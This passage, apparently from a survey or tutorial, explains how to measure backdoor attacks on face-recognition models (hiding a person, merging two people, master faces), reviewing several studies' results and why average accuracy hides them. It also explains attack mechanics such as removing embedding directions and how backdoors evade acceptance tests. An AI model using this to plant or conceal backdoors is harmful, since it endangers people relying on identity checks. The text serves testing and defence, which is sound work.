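If a backdoor affects people who appear in a share q of the test pairs, and accuracy on those pairs falls by d points, average accuracy falls by q × d points. LFW has 3,000 same-person pairs for 4,281 people, or about 0.7 per person. A backdoor that made the model reject every same-person pair for one of these people would lower average accuracy by about 0.01 points.

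Making the model confuse two people would be even harder to notice. The error appears only if the test compares those two people, and LFW includes 3,000 different-person pairs out of about 16.5 million possible pairs. The chance that it includes a given pair chosen at random is about one in 5,500.

Zehavi and colleagues' model had 99.32% benign accuracy but failed to match two photographs of the hidden person about 97% of the time. In a milder case, Gu and colleagues' bomb trigger reduced accuracy on speed-limit signs far more than it reduced average accuracy.

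The attack can also harm people the attacker did not target. When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten people in one model, benign accuracy fell by 0.48 percentage points, or about 29 extra errors on LFW. They expect such errors to affect people whose vectors happen to lie close to those of the hidden people, or to a combination of those vectors. If so, a few individuals could account for most of the extra errors, but Zehavi and colleagues report only the average.

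Error rates for each person would reveal a backdoor that affects only a few people. A tester with ten photographs of someone can form 45 same-person pairs and calculate that person's false non-match rate (FNMR) before and after the attack. With 1,000 people, a backdoor that broke 44 of one person's 45 pairs would raise the average FNMR by only 0.1 percentage points, but that person's own rate would rise from near zero to 98%. This takes little extra work, since Fogliato and colleagues already compute a rate for each person before averaging them into an overall FNMR. A person's false match rate (FMR), calculated from comparisons with everyone else, would similarly reveal two people whom the model had begun to confuse.

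LFW is a poor source for such figures because 4,069 of its 5,749 people have only one photograph. According to its website, it also has no babies, very few children or people over 80, and a relatively small proportion of women, and is too small to support strong conclusions about subgroups. If 60 of the 6,000 pairs showed people over 80 and a backdoor caused 12 more errors among them, accuracy for that group would fall by 20 percentage points, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2.

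Checking accuracy separately for thousands of people can cause false alarms, since any retrained model will recognize some people less accurately by chance. The tester can measure how often that happens by comparing two clean models, and can use new photographs to retest anyone for whom accuracy drops unusually far. A company that ran this check on all its employees would probably find an employee hidden by a backdoor, but it would miss a hidden stranger whose photographs it did not have.

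## Attack success when the model compares pairs of faces

An embedding model does not output names, so a tester measures attack success on pairs of photographs instead of counting how often the model names the target. The attacker's aim determines which pairs the tester should use.

In the table, M(x, y) is 1 if the backdoored model classifies photographs x and y as a match at its threshold, and 0 otherwise. T(x) is photograph x with the trigger added.

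| Attacker's aim | Pairs to test | Attack success rate (ASR) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide person A | Two different photographs of A (a and a′) | Pr[M(a, a′) = 0] | 36 of A's 45 pairs fail to match: 80% |
| Merge persons A and B | One photograph of A and one of B (a and b) | Pr[M(a, b) = 1] | 90 of 100 pairs match: 90% |
| All-to-one | Two different people who both carry the trigger (x and y) | Pr[M(T(x), T(y)) = 1] | 171 of 190 pairs match: 90% |
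| Master face | One attacking face (m) and a person who enrolled normally (e) | Pr[M(m, e) = 1] | The face matches 4,000 of 5,000 people: 80% |

The first rate is the false non-match rate (FNMR) on pairs of images of one person. The other three are false match rates (FMRs), each measured only on the pairs that matter to the attacker.

Zehavi and colleagues define the first two attacks, hiding one person and merging two. Hiding someone can stop a camera network from linking two sightings of that person, and merging two people lets one travel on the other's passport. Both attacks have high success rates on FaceNet. Merging works in both directions because the model's output doesn't depend on the order of the photographs.

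Le Roux and colleagues use the other two definitions. In an all-to-one attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later can pass as the insider. In a master-face attack, which needs no insider, the attacker wears the trigger to match people who enrolled without it. Some of their models matched every pair when both faces carried the trigger, but at most 15.2% of pairs when only one did.

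The all-to-one rate excludes pairs that show the same person twice, just as the stricter ASR for classifiers excludes the target's own photographs. This makes little difference in Le Roux and colleagues' benchmark. Its 2,048 live photographs form 2,088,960 pairs of different people and only 7,168 pairs of the same person, so including the same-person pairs would give a failed attack an ASR of about 0.3%.

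As with classifiers, all four rates need a baseline from the clean model, here measured on the same pairs at a stated threshold.

### Why 190 pairs are not 190 trials

Suppose 20 people each pose for one photograph with the trigger. Each photograph can be paired with 19 others, so there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 distinct pairs. In general, n photographs give n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

Now suppose that one person's hand covers the trigger, so that photograph matches none of the others. The 19 pairs that include it fail, and the ASR falls from 100% to 90% (171 out of 190). If a second person's hand also covers the trigger, the ASR falls to 80.5%. One photograph changes the result by about ten points, which a single failure in 190 separate trials could not do.

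Fogliato and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an error rate when the test uses every possible pair. With one photograph per person, it implies that n people provide as much information as

[n(n − 1)/2] / [1 + 2(n − 2)ρ]

independent pairs. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs that share a person. With 20 people, each pair shares a person with 36 others, so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

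| Correlation (ρ) | Independent pairs that 190 pairs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 19 |
| 0.50 (the maximum) | 10 |

The covered trigger is close to the worst case, with a correlation of about 0.49. Treating the 190 pairs as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 85% to 93.5%. An effective sample of ten pairs widens the interval to about 60% to 98%. Ten is also the number of pairs that 20 people can form if nobody appears twice. Fogliato and colleagues use half the number of people as the minimum effective sample size for false matches.

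Ignoring the overlap between pairs becomes a more serious mistake as people are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, while the information can grow only in proportion to the number of people. In Fogliato and colleagues' simulations, intervals that ignored the overlap contained the true value of the false match rate less and less often as the test grew. Their adjusted Wilson interval avoids this problem. It also suits very successful attacks. Some common alternatives resample the data, and if every pair in the test succeeded, every resample gives 100% and the interval has zero width.

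A perfect score has the same problem. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) describe the "Rule of 3" in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*: if N independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. For 190 independent successes, the rule would put the ASR above 98.4%. But if failures come from individual photographs, as with the covered trigger, the test has only 20 independent trials, one per photograph. Up to 15% of photographs could then fail, and since both photographs in a pair have to work, the ASR could be as low as 0.85², or about 72%.

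The same caution applies to attacks that hide one person. Zehavi and colleagues set aside a tenth of the person's photographs and test every pair among them, so 200 photographs would leave 20 for the test, which form 190 pairs. These pairs show how well the attack hides that person, but showing how well it hides people in general requires testing more people. Mansfield and Wayman make the same point about ordinary error rates, noting that ten pairs from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one pair from each of 1,000. They advise testers to recruit as many people as is practical before collecting more samples from each.

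### The master-key experiment

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) tested a master-face attack in which the attacker's own face is the key. The attacker enters an enrolled person's PIN and looks into the camera. If the attack works, the model declares a match. The attacker need not choose the victim in advance, and the victim may even enrol after the attacker plants the backdoor.

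Guo and colleagues attacked a Siamese network, which passes two photographs through identical copies of the same feature extractor. Each copy produces 1,792 numbers. The network takes the absolute difference between the two sets, and two decision layers turn the differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person. The system declares a match if the probability is above 0.5. Guo and colleagues kept a ready-made feature extractor fixed and trained only the decision layers, so the whole backdoor is in those layers.

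The researchers took their training data from VGGFace2 and removed 564 people who also appear in the test collections. This left 8,077 people and more than 20 million training pairs. They poisoned 1%, 2% or 3% of these pairs.

The three authors served as the attackers, or "owners" of the master face. Each supplied ten photographs for training and three others for testing, taken with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds and poses. This is a much harder test than reusing a training photograph. There were nine backdoored models, one for each owner at each of three poison rates, and one clean model.

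The researchers calculated the ASR on LFW by comparing each test photograph with one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in the collection and counting the matches. They measured benign accuracy on the standard 6,000 LFW pairs. For each owner, the table lists the results for each of three photographs, then the share of people whom at least one of the three matched.

| Owner | Poison rate | Benign accuracy | ASR, one try (photographs 1, 2, 3) | ASR, three tries |
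|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.51% | 1.10%, 1.25%, 1.28% | 1.62% |
| 1 | 1% | 94.21% | 65.38%, 77.33%, 75.56% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 93.51% | 90.29%, 97.08%, 97.33% | 98.69% |
| 1 | 3% | 94.36% | 91.75%, 98.23%, 97.48% | 99.14% |
| 2 | None | 94.51% | 0.6%, 0.55%, 1.15% | 1.52% |
| 2 | 1% | 94.29% | 70.67%, 70.55%, 68.86% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 94.26% | 86.82%, 86.71%, 81.79% | 94.73% |
| 2 | 3% | 93.62% | 96.25%, 97.48%, 93.12% | 98.93% |
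| 3 | None | 94.51% | 1.55%, 1.78%, 1.44% | 2.68% |
| 3 | 1% | 93.46% | 79.3%, 56.14%, 72.53% | 86.23% |
| 3 | 2% | 93.14% | 96.68%, 83.03%, 93.51% | 98.37% |
| 3 | 3% | 93.15% | 98.17%, 85.11%, 95.96% | 99.07% |

At a poison rate of 3%, each photograph matched between 85% and 98% of the people in LFW. On the clean model, the same photographs matched between 0.55% and 1.78%, so chance resemblance explains almost none of the attack's success. The attack success rate rose with the poison rate for every photograph.

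The lowest result at the 3% poison rate came from owner 3's second photograph, which shows the face from the side. Guo and colleagues point out that most of the training photographs were frontal. The result was 13 points lower than for the same owner's first photograph, while the sampling error for 5,749 independent comparisons would be less than half a point. The experiment has over 50,000 comparisons for each poison rate, but they involve only nine photographs of three attackers. It is therefore strong evidence that the attack can work, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work for another attacker.

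Guo and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not impair performance on ordinary faces, but the accuracy figures leave this unclear. All nine backdoored models were less accurate than the clean one, by between 0.15 and 1.37 percentage points, or about 9 to 82 of the 6,000 pairs. The clean model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the largest drop is more than four times that. But the drops do not grow steadily with the poison rate, and there was only one clean training run. If the backdoor made no difference and the ten runs varied only by chance, the clean model would still be the most accurate one time in ten.

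Even the clean model was weak. It made about 330 errors on LFW, compared with 39 for the FaceNet model that Zehavi and colleagues attacked. It also matched the owners with strangers far more often than a secure system should. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US government online services, require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better, but the clean model matched photograph 1 of owner 1 with about one person in 90. NIST's limit covers impostors who present their own face and make no special effort. A master-key attacker does the same, so a test of the limit would probably miss the backdoor unless the attacker took part in the test.

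The decision layers may also have made the attack easier. Many current systems have no such layers and compare the two vectors directly. Zehavi and colleagues explain that the vectors of different people tend to be almost perpendicular, which makes it hard for one master face to match many people. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, no vector could have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with more than six of them, because the squares of the similarities cannot add up to more than 1. Trained decision layers do not have this limit. This could help explain why Le Roux and colleagues, who attacked models that compare vectors directly, had much less success with master faces.

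Guo and colleagues repeated the test on YouTube Faces, using the middle frame of each video and one image of each of 1,595 people. They report results only for owner 3 and say the other two gave similar results. The clean model was 85.9% accurate, and the backdoored models scored 85.92%, 85.66% and 85.71% at poison rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to training on still photographs and testing on video frames.

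The attack worked better on the YouTube Faces frames than on LFW. At a poison rate of 3%, the three photographs matched 98.93%, 91.45% and 97.5% of people. The clean model also made more false matches, between 2.56% and 3.21%, but this increase is too small to explain the whole difference at lower poison rates. With 1% poisoning, for example, the ASR of the side-view photograph rose from 56.14% on LFW to 67.82%. The people in YouTube Faces are a subset of those in LFW, so this test only adds new images of the same people.

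### Success over several tries

A door or phone usually lets people try again after a failed match. Mansfield and Wayman therefore reserve "false match rate" for single comparisons and "false accept rate" for transactions, which may include several attempts, although many papers use the terms interchangeably. An ASR for one try is a rate per comparison, and an ASR for three tries is a rate per transaction.

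Guo and colleagues assume that the system allows three tries and that the attacker uses a different test photograph for each. The attack succeeds against an enrolled person if at least one photograph matches:

ASR₃ = 1 − (people whom none of the three photographs matched) / (all enrolled people)

If the tries were independent, the single-try results would be enough to calculate this. For owner 1 at a poison rate of 1%, the three photographs failed against 34.62%, 22.67% and 24.44% of people. The chance that all three fail would be the product of these figures:

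1 − 0.3462 × 0.2267 × 0.2444 ≈ 98.1%

The measured rate was 83.8%. If the tries were independent, the attacker would fail to impersonate about 110 people in a collection of 5,749 after three tries each. At the measured rate, that number is about 930.

The gap arises because the photographs tended to fail against the same people. Photograph 2 failed against 22.67% of the people in LFW, and all three failed against 16.2%. When photograph 2 failed, the other two therefore both failed about 71% of the time. If the photographs had failed independently, that figure would have been only about 8%. Adding the other two photographs to photograph 2 thus raised the success rate by only 6.5 points, from 77.33% to 83.8%.

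These figures fit well with a simple explanation in which about 16% of the enrolled photographs never match the attacker and the tries are independent for the rest. The expected ASR over three tries would then be almost exactly 84%. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened, but it matters because NIST's guidelines allow up to five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate checks against fake faces, before they require a delay between attempts. If 16% of the photographs never matched, the ASR would stay near 84% even after ten tries, whereas ten fully independent tries at these success rates would almost certainly get the attacker in.

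The other measured rates are also lower than independent tries would give. At a poison rate of 1%, independent tries would give 97.3% for owner 2 and 97.5% for owner 3, but the measured values were 84% and 86.23%. On YouTube Faces, they would give 98.9% for owner 3, but the measured value was 90.26%. Chance matches on the clean model also overlap, since independent tries would give owner 1 an ASR of 3.6% on LFW and the measured value was 1.62%.

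Three real tries at a door might overlap even more, because someone who tries three times within a minute faces the same camera in the same light. Guo and colleagues varied the camera, lighting and pose between their test photographs, so a closer estimate would need photographs taken in quick succession.

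## A worked case: hiding one person or merging two in FaceNet

The master-key experiment had only three attackers. Zehavi and colleagues, whose backdoors need no trigger, averaged each of their main results over 100 attacks on randomly chosen people. They published the study in January 2023 and revised it in June 2024. The revision changed how the merging attack works, so the results for that attack differ between the two versions.

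### How the experiments work

The researchers attacked two pretrained FaceNet models with the same architecture, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace, another large collection of faces. Both models turn a photograph into a vector of 512 numbers, scale it to length 1, and compare two faces by the squared distance between their vectors. This squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for perpendicular ones. Two faces count as a match when it is below the threshold.

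For each attack, the researchers pick one person to hide, or two to merge, from Pins Face Recognition, a public collection of labelled photographs. They use 90% of each chosen person's photographs to compute the edit and the rest to measure the attack success rate (ASR). They draw a new random split for every attack so that the results don't depend on a single split.

Benign accuracy is measured on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) or its lookalike version, SLLFW, while attack success is measured on the Pins photographs. Both measurements use the threshold fitted to the LFW or SLLFW benchmark.

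### What removing a direction does

FaceNet maps photographs of one person to a narrow cone of vectors, and the cones of different people are roughly perpendicular. To hide someone, the attacker edits the model so that it removes the average direction of that person's cone from every vector. Zehavi and colleagues compare this to flattening a globe onto the plane of its equator. Points clustered around the north pole end up on all sides of the centre, while a cluster elsewhere stays together.

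Suppose each photograph's vector has a component of 0.8 along the target's average direction, and the rest, with length 0.6, points in a direction unrelated to the other photographs. Two photographs of the target then have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Removing the average direction leaves only the unrelated parts, and the similarity falls to 0.

Suppose another person's two photographs also have a similarity of 0.64, but their vectors have a component of only 0.05 along the removed direction. Their similarity falls from 0.640 to 0.639. A component about this large is normal for a stranger, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

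Some pairs of real photographs of the same person still match after the attack, probably because pictures from the same year or in the same pose share features that the average direction does not capture.

To merge two people, the attacker removes the difference between their average directions, which moves both averages to the point halfway between them. This amounts to turning the globe until one person's cluster lies directly above the other's and then flattening it.

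### Why the threshold moves the two attacks in opposite directions

These are the revised version's results for the model trained on VGGFace2. Its clean accuracy on LFW was 99.35%.

| Attack | Backdoored benign accuracy, LFW | ASR, LFW threshold | ASR, SLLFW threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one person | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.48% |
| Merge two people | 99.30% | 94.82% | 77.48% |

On LFW, both attacks nearly always work, and the backdoored models misjudge only two or three more of the 6,000 pairs than the clean model does. Chance explains very little of this success. The clean model makes 39 errors on LFW, so even if they all fell on the same kind of pair, matching or non-matching, it would misjudge only 1.3% of those 3,000 pairs. The people in Pins may be somewhat harder or easier to recognise than those in LFW, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

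With SLLFW's threshold, the failure rate of hiding falls from 2.59% to 0.52%, while that of merging rises from 5.18% to 22.52%. Zehavi and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold. The vectors of SLLFW's lookalikes are closer together than those of random strangers, so the threshold has to be stricter to tell them apart. A stricter threshold makes any two images less likely to match, which makes hiding a person easier and merging two people harder.

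The design supports this explanation because the ASR photographs come from Pins in both cases. Apart from chance differences in which people the researchers sampled, switching from LFW to SLLFW can affect the ASR only through the threshold.

The table below shows the effect on three invented pairs.

| Pair | Squared distance | Threshold 1.10 | Threshold 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of an unaffected person | 0.72 | Match | Match |
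| Two similar photographs of a hidden person | 1.04 | Match: attack fails | No match: attack succeeds |
| One photograph of each merged person | 1.06 | Match: attack succeeds | No match: attack fails |

The model trained on CASIA-WebFace behaved the same way when the attack hid someone. In the 2023 version, its attack success rate was 97.68% with the LFW threshold and 99.42% with the SLLFW threshold. Its benign accuracy on LFW rose from 98.30% to 98.33%, a change of two pairs.

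An operator who suspects a backdoor therefore cannot choose a threshold that protects against both attacks. A stricter threshold would stop more merged travellers at a passport gate, but in a camera network it would make a hidden person harder to follow. Averaging the two ASRs would obscure this tradeoff, because the fall in one would partly cancel the rise in the other.

### Why merging needs stretching

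Merging is at a disadvantage because it spreads out the cluster it creates. If the two average directions are perpendicular, the point halfway between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the origin. The differences between individual photographs hardly shrink, because the edit removes just one direction. When the model then scales each vector back to length 1, it multiplies the distances within each person's cluster by √2, which doubles the squared distances.

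The factor is exactly 2 only for a very tight cluster. For the looser cluster in the earlier example, with components of 0.8 and 0.6, the squared distance between two photographs of the same merged person rises from 0.72 to 1.06. The squared distance between a photograph of one merged person and a photograph of the other is also 1.06, which is larger than between two photographs of anyone else.

Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space along the direction that the merged people now share. This lengthens the shared part of each vector relative to the differences between photographs, so the cluster tightens again. Stretching by a factor of √2 exactly undoes the widening in the example, and stretching further makes the merged cluster tighter than either original.

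Stretching affects anyone whose vector has a component along the stretched direction. For example, two strangers might have a similarity of 0.30 and each have a component of 0.3 along that direction.

| Stretch factor | Similarity of the two merged people | Similarity of the two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the merged people would not match without stretching, but a stretch factor of 3 would make the strangers match as well, so the attacker has to choose something in between. Increasing the factor raises attack success but lowers benign accuracy, and a published pair of these figures describes only one stretch factor.

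The two versions of the study give a rough idea of the size of this trade-off. The 2023 version merged people without stretching and tested four pairs of celebrities who look very different. The ASR ranged from 86.18% for Barack Obama and Elon Musk to 91.51% for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. The 2024 version used stretching, and its average ASR was 94.82%. With four merged pairs in one model, benign accuracy was 99.19% in the 2023 version and 98.98% in the 2024 version, so the drop from the clean model grew from 0.16 to 0.37 percentage points. Both changes are in the direction expected from the geometry, but the comparison is not controlled, because the 2024 average covers randomly chosen people.

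The researchers chose those four pairs because they expected people who differ in sex, skin colour or age to be the hardest to merge. Yet the attack had its highest ASR on a man and a woman with different skin colours, and its lowest on two men. If the model already places nearly all different people at right angles to each other, a difference in appearance adds little distance for the attack to overcome. How tightly each person's own images cluster may matter more, although four pairs are too few to tell.

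### Several backdoors in one model

Because each edit removes only one of 512 directions, several attackers can plant backdoors in the same model without knowing about each other. Zehavi and colleagues tested this by hiding ten celebrities one after another, each time treating the already backdoored model as clean. In the 2023 version, the ASR for each celebrity stayed within 0.91 percentage points of its value when that person was the only one hidden, and the lowest of the ten ASRs was 96.30%.

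Combining the backdoors in one model harmed benign accuracy more than it harmed the attacks. Hiding the same ten people in separate models lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points per model, or 0.28 in total. Hiding all ten in one model lowered it by 0.48 points, to 98.87%. The extra loss, about 12 of the 6,000 pairs, is consistent with the expected harm to other people whose vectors resemble a combination of the hidden people's vectors.

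Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, took this much further while testing a way to detect pairs of photographs that the attack affects. They used FaceNet trained on VGGFace2, tested it on LFW, and built 2,000 backdoored models, half with one merged pair each and half with four hidden people each. In a separate test, they increased the number of backdoors in one model to see how benign accuracy changed.

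| Study | Backdoors in one model | Drop in benign accuracy (points) | Drop per backdoor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zehavi and colleagues | 1 hidden person | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Zehavi and colleagues | 10 hidden people | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Khan and colleagues | 40 hidden people | about 3 | about 0.08 |
| Zehavi and colleagues | 1 merged pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zehavi and colleagues | 4 merged pairs | 0.37 | 0.09 |
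| Khan and colleagues | 40 merged pairs | 10.0 | 0.25 |

Each backdoor lowers benign accuracy by more as the attacker adds more of them. The two studies are not fully comparable. Khan and colleagues start from a clean accuracy of 99.8%, which suggests that they prepared the photographs or measured accuracy differently. But the gap between three points and ten comes from a single study. Hiding 40 people and merging 40 pairs each remove 40 directions, so the number of directions cannot explain the gap. Repeated stretching could explain it, but the paper does not specify whether its merging attack includes that step.

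The attack success rates also diverge at this scale. Khan and colleagues found that merging stayed effective as they added pairs, but it caused more false matches among everyone else, so merging too many people can reveal the backdoor. Hiding more people worked slightly better at first, but the attack then weakened as the model began to recognise hidden people again.

With 40 merged pairs, about one ordinary decision in ten is wrong, and almost any acceptance test would reveal that. With one pair, the loss in benign accuracy is well within the sampling error of LFW. Results for a single backdoor are therefore weak evidence about a public model that several people may have edited.

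### Where the definitions and the measurements part

The study's formal goals do not always match what its experiments measure. In the 2024 version, the condition for preserved accuracy requires the clean and backdoored models to declare a match equally often on ordinary pairs. Two models can satisfy that condition and still make very different errors. In the earlier example of twenty pairs, the model at a threshold of 0.50 matched nine same-person pairs and one different-person pair, for an accuracy of 90%. A model that matched five pairs of each kind would also declare ten matches, but its accuracy would be 50%.

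The experiments avoid this problem because they count correct decisions. The 2023 version also used accuracy in its condition, but it defined benign accuracy over random pairs of photographs. In a collection of 1,000 people with equal numbers of photographs, only about one random pair in 1,000 shows the same person. A model that classified every pair as different people would have a benign accuracy of about 99.9%. On LFW, where half the pairs show the same person, that model would score 50%, so the balanced test set reveals a failure that the definition would miss.

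The 2023 version also set goals of more than 99% accuracy for the clean model and an ASR above 99% for the backdoored model, meaning that it is right on fewer than 1% of the attacker's pairs. The results did not meet both goals on any benchmark. On LFW, the better clean model was accurate enough, but hiding had an ASR of only 97.38%. On SLLFW, hiding had an ASR of 99.33%, but the clean model's accuracy was 94.85%. The attack is still very strong in practice, so the 99% goals are better read as an ideal.

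A larger gap is that neither measure includes pairs of photographs of the same merged person, although the widening of the cluster affects these pairs directly. Benign accuracy leaves out the attacker's chosen people, and the merging ASR counts only pairs with one photograph of each merged person.

Suppose an attacker merges their own face with an employee's. In the example without stretching, the employee's photographs are 1.06 apart instead of 0.72. If the door's threshold is 1.00, the employee can no longer get in and will probably complain. In this simplified example, a merged person matches their own photographs exactly as often as the other person's, so an ASR of 77.48% would mean that more than a fifth of the employee's own attempts also fail. Real photographs of one person share more features than the example assumes, so the true failure rate is likely to be lower, but it could still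 be high enough to expose the attack. The researchers could measure it using only the photographs they had already set aside for the ASR.

Pairs of a chosen person and a stranger are also missing. A hidden person's vectors scatter in all directions, and a few could land near someone else's. This should be rare in 511 dimensions, but a camera network that searches a large gallery makes many such comparisons.

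### Models other than FaceNet

The 2026 experiments by Khan and colleagues again used FaceNet, which dates from 2015, so they cannot show how well the attack works on newer designs. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) studied several leading pretrained systems and found that the attack worked less well on them. The vectors these systems produce lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, so some of the numbers in each vector add little information.

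Both the ASR and benign accuracy could be worse than on FaceNet if a model has fewer useful dimensions. The similarity of two random directions in d dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.04 for 512 dimensions and 0.125 for 64. With fewer dimensions, a hidden person's scattered photographs would more often resemble each other by chance, and each removed direction would take away a larger share of what distinguishes everyone else.

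Bowditch and colleagues nevertheless call this property a weak defence and propose a change to the attack that overcomes it. A low ASR for the original edit on a newer model therefore does not show that the model resists hiding and merging, so a tester would have to try the adapted version too.

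## Reading both numbers at a fixed false match rate

The FaceNet experiments used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a test where half of the pairs show the same person. The operator of a locked door would usually choose the threshold differently, because a false match lets a stranger in, often without anyone noticing, while a false non-match makes a genuine user try again or ask a guard for help. The operator decides what false match rate to tolerate, sets the threshold that gives this rate, and accepts the resulting false non-match rate (FNMR).

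The tolerated false match rate (FMR) is often very low. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, NIST's test of one-to-one matching uses a default FMR of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of about 1.1% on photographs from border crossings.

To judge a backdoor, a tester starts with an FMR that an operator might choose, such as α = 1 in 1,000. The tester runs the backdoored model on many ordinary pairs of different people and sets the threshold so that a share α of their scores exceed it. At this threshold, the tester measures the FNMR on ordinary pairs and the attack success rate. For comparison, the tester measures the clean model's FNMR at the threshold that gives that model the same FMR.

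The chosen FMR also gives a rough baseline for attacks that cause false matches. At an FMR of 1 in 10, a master face that matched 10% of people would be no better than an ordinary face, but at 1 in 1,000 the same success rate would be 100 times the baseline. For an attack that hides someone, the baseline is the clean model's FNMR, which rises as the FMR falls.

The standard Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) test is too small for setting thresholds at low FMRs. It has 3,000 pairs of different people, so an FMR of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to three false matches, and one pair of lookalikes could noticeably change the threshold. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to less than one false match. Testers can form many more pairs from the people in LFW, but pairs that share a person provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

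### What the area under the curve averages away

An error trade-off curve shows both error rates as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the FNMR against the FMR. The FMR axis is usually logarithmic, so the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gets as much space as the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of same-person pairs that match, which is 1 − FNMR, against the FMR.

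Many papers summarise the ROC curve by the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

The earlier example has ten same-person pairs and ten different-person pairs, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to choose one of each. The same-person pair has the lower score in three of them: 0.55 against 0.58, 0.43 against 0.58, and 0.43 against 0.47. The AUC is therefore 97%.

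The AUC is also one minus the average FNMR over every FMR from 0 to 100%:

AUC = 1 − ∫₀¹ FNMR(α) dα

In the example, the FNMR is 20% before the first false match, 10% between the first and the second, and zero after that. Each false match adds 10 percentage points to the FMR, so the average FNMR is 0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 3%, which again gives an AUC of 97%.

This average gives equal weight to every FMR, including the many that no operator would accept. FMRs from zero to 1 in 1,000 make up only 0.1% of the full range. An attack that always failed in that range and always succeeded outside it would have an AUC of 99.9%, although it would never open a door with its FMR set to 1 in 1,000.

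### A hat that works only at a loose threshold

In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks designed for closed-set classifiers still work when a model compares people who were not in its training data. They used four face-recognition models (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace), between 5 and 100 training identities, and triggers that included a hat, sunglasses and a red square. They report the false non-match rate (FNMR) at four false match rates, separately for photographs with and without the trigger. The FNMR on triggered photographs is the share of attempts in which the model fails to link the trigger to the target, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − FNMR.

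These are the results on LFW for FaceNet with the hat trigger and 100 training identities.

| FMR | FNMR on ordinary photographs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.5% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 21.9% | 78.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44.6% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67.3% | 7.6% |

At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the hat fails more than seven times in ten, even though the AUC on triggered photographs is 99.0%. The AUC barely reflects these failures because FMRs up to 1 in 1,000 together account for less than 0.1 of the 1.0 percentage points that separate it from a perfect score. Treating the last column as the success rate at a real door assumes that the threshold was set on ordinary pairs, as an operator would set it.

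An ASR of 28.4% could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but the model would probably never be deployed, because it rejects 44.6% of ordinary same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Voth and colleagues also conclude that models with such high error rates are unlikely to be used in practice, since the original models perform much better.

Benign accuracy would make the damage look smaller. On a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10 gives an accuracy of 100% − (10% + 5.5%)/2, or about 92%. The best threshold gives at least that accuracy. So a model can have a benign accuracy above 92% and still have an FNMR of 44.6% at a setting that a door might use.

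Two attacks with the same AUC can also differ greatly in ASR at a low FMR. With the hat trigger, ArcFace has an AUC of 99.8% on triggered photographs with either 10 or 100 training identities. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, however, the ASR is 10.8% with 10 identities and 51.0% with 100.

The backdoor was sometimes strong. With 25 training identities, the hat had an ASR of 89.8% on ArcFace at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, but the model rejected 66.7% of ordinary same-person pairs. By contrast, the red square had an AUC between 46% and 58% on MagFace and QMagFace, about what guessing would give. Across the hat, the red square and two kinds of sunglasses, the lowest FNMR on ordinary LFW photographs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 was 34.9%, which is too high for any of these models to work well for access control.

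To overcome this problem, Voth and colleagues propose a new loss function, the quantity to be minimised in training. According to Dane's bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023), one part of the function rewards normal behaviour when there is no trigger, and the other rewards malicious behaviour when there is one. Training on a short list of names rewards a model only for telling those people apart, so an explicit reward for normal behaviour addresses the weakness in the table. Dane calls the attack highly effective, but it requires control of the training process, because an attacker who can only poison the data can't choose the loss function.

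### Five extractors that learned the backdoor from data alone

Le Roux and colleagues had much more success without a special loss function. They trained five feature extractors on MS1MV2, a collection of 5.8 million photographs of 85,742 people. They used standard large-margin losses, which push the vectors of different people apart by at least a set margin. They then trained each clean extractor for another 70 passes (epochs) through a poisoned version of the collection.

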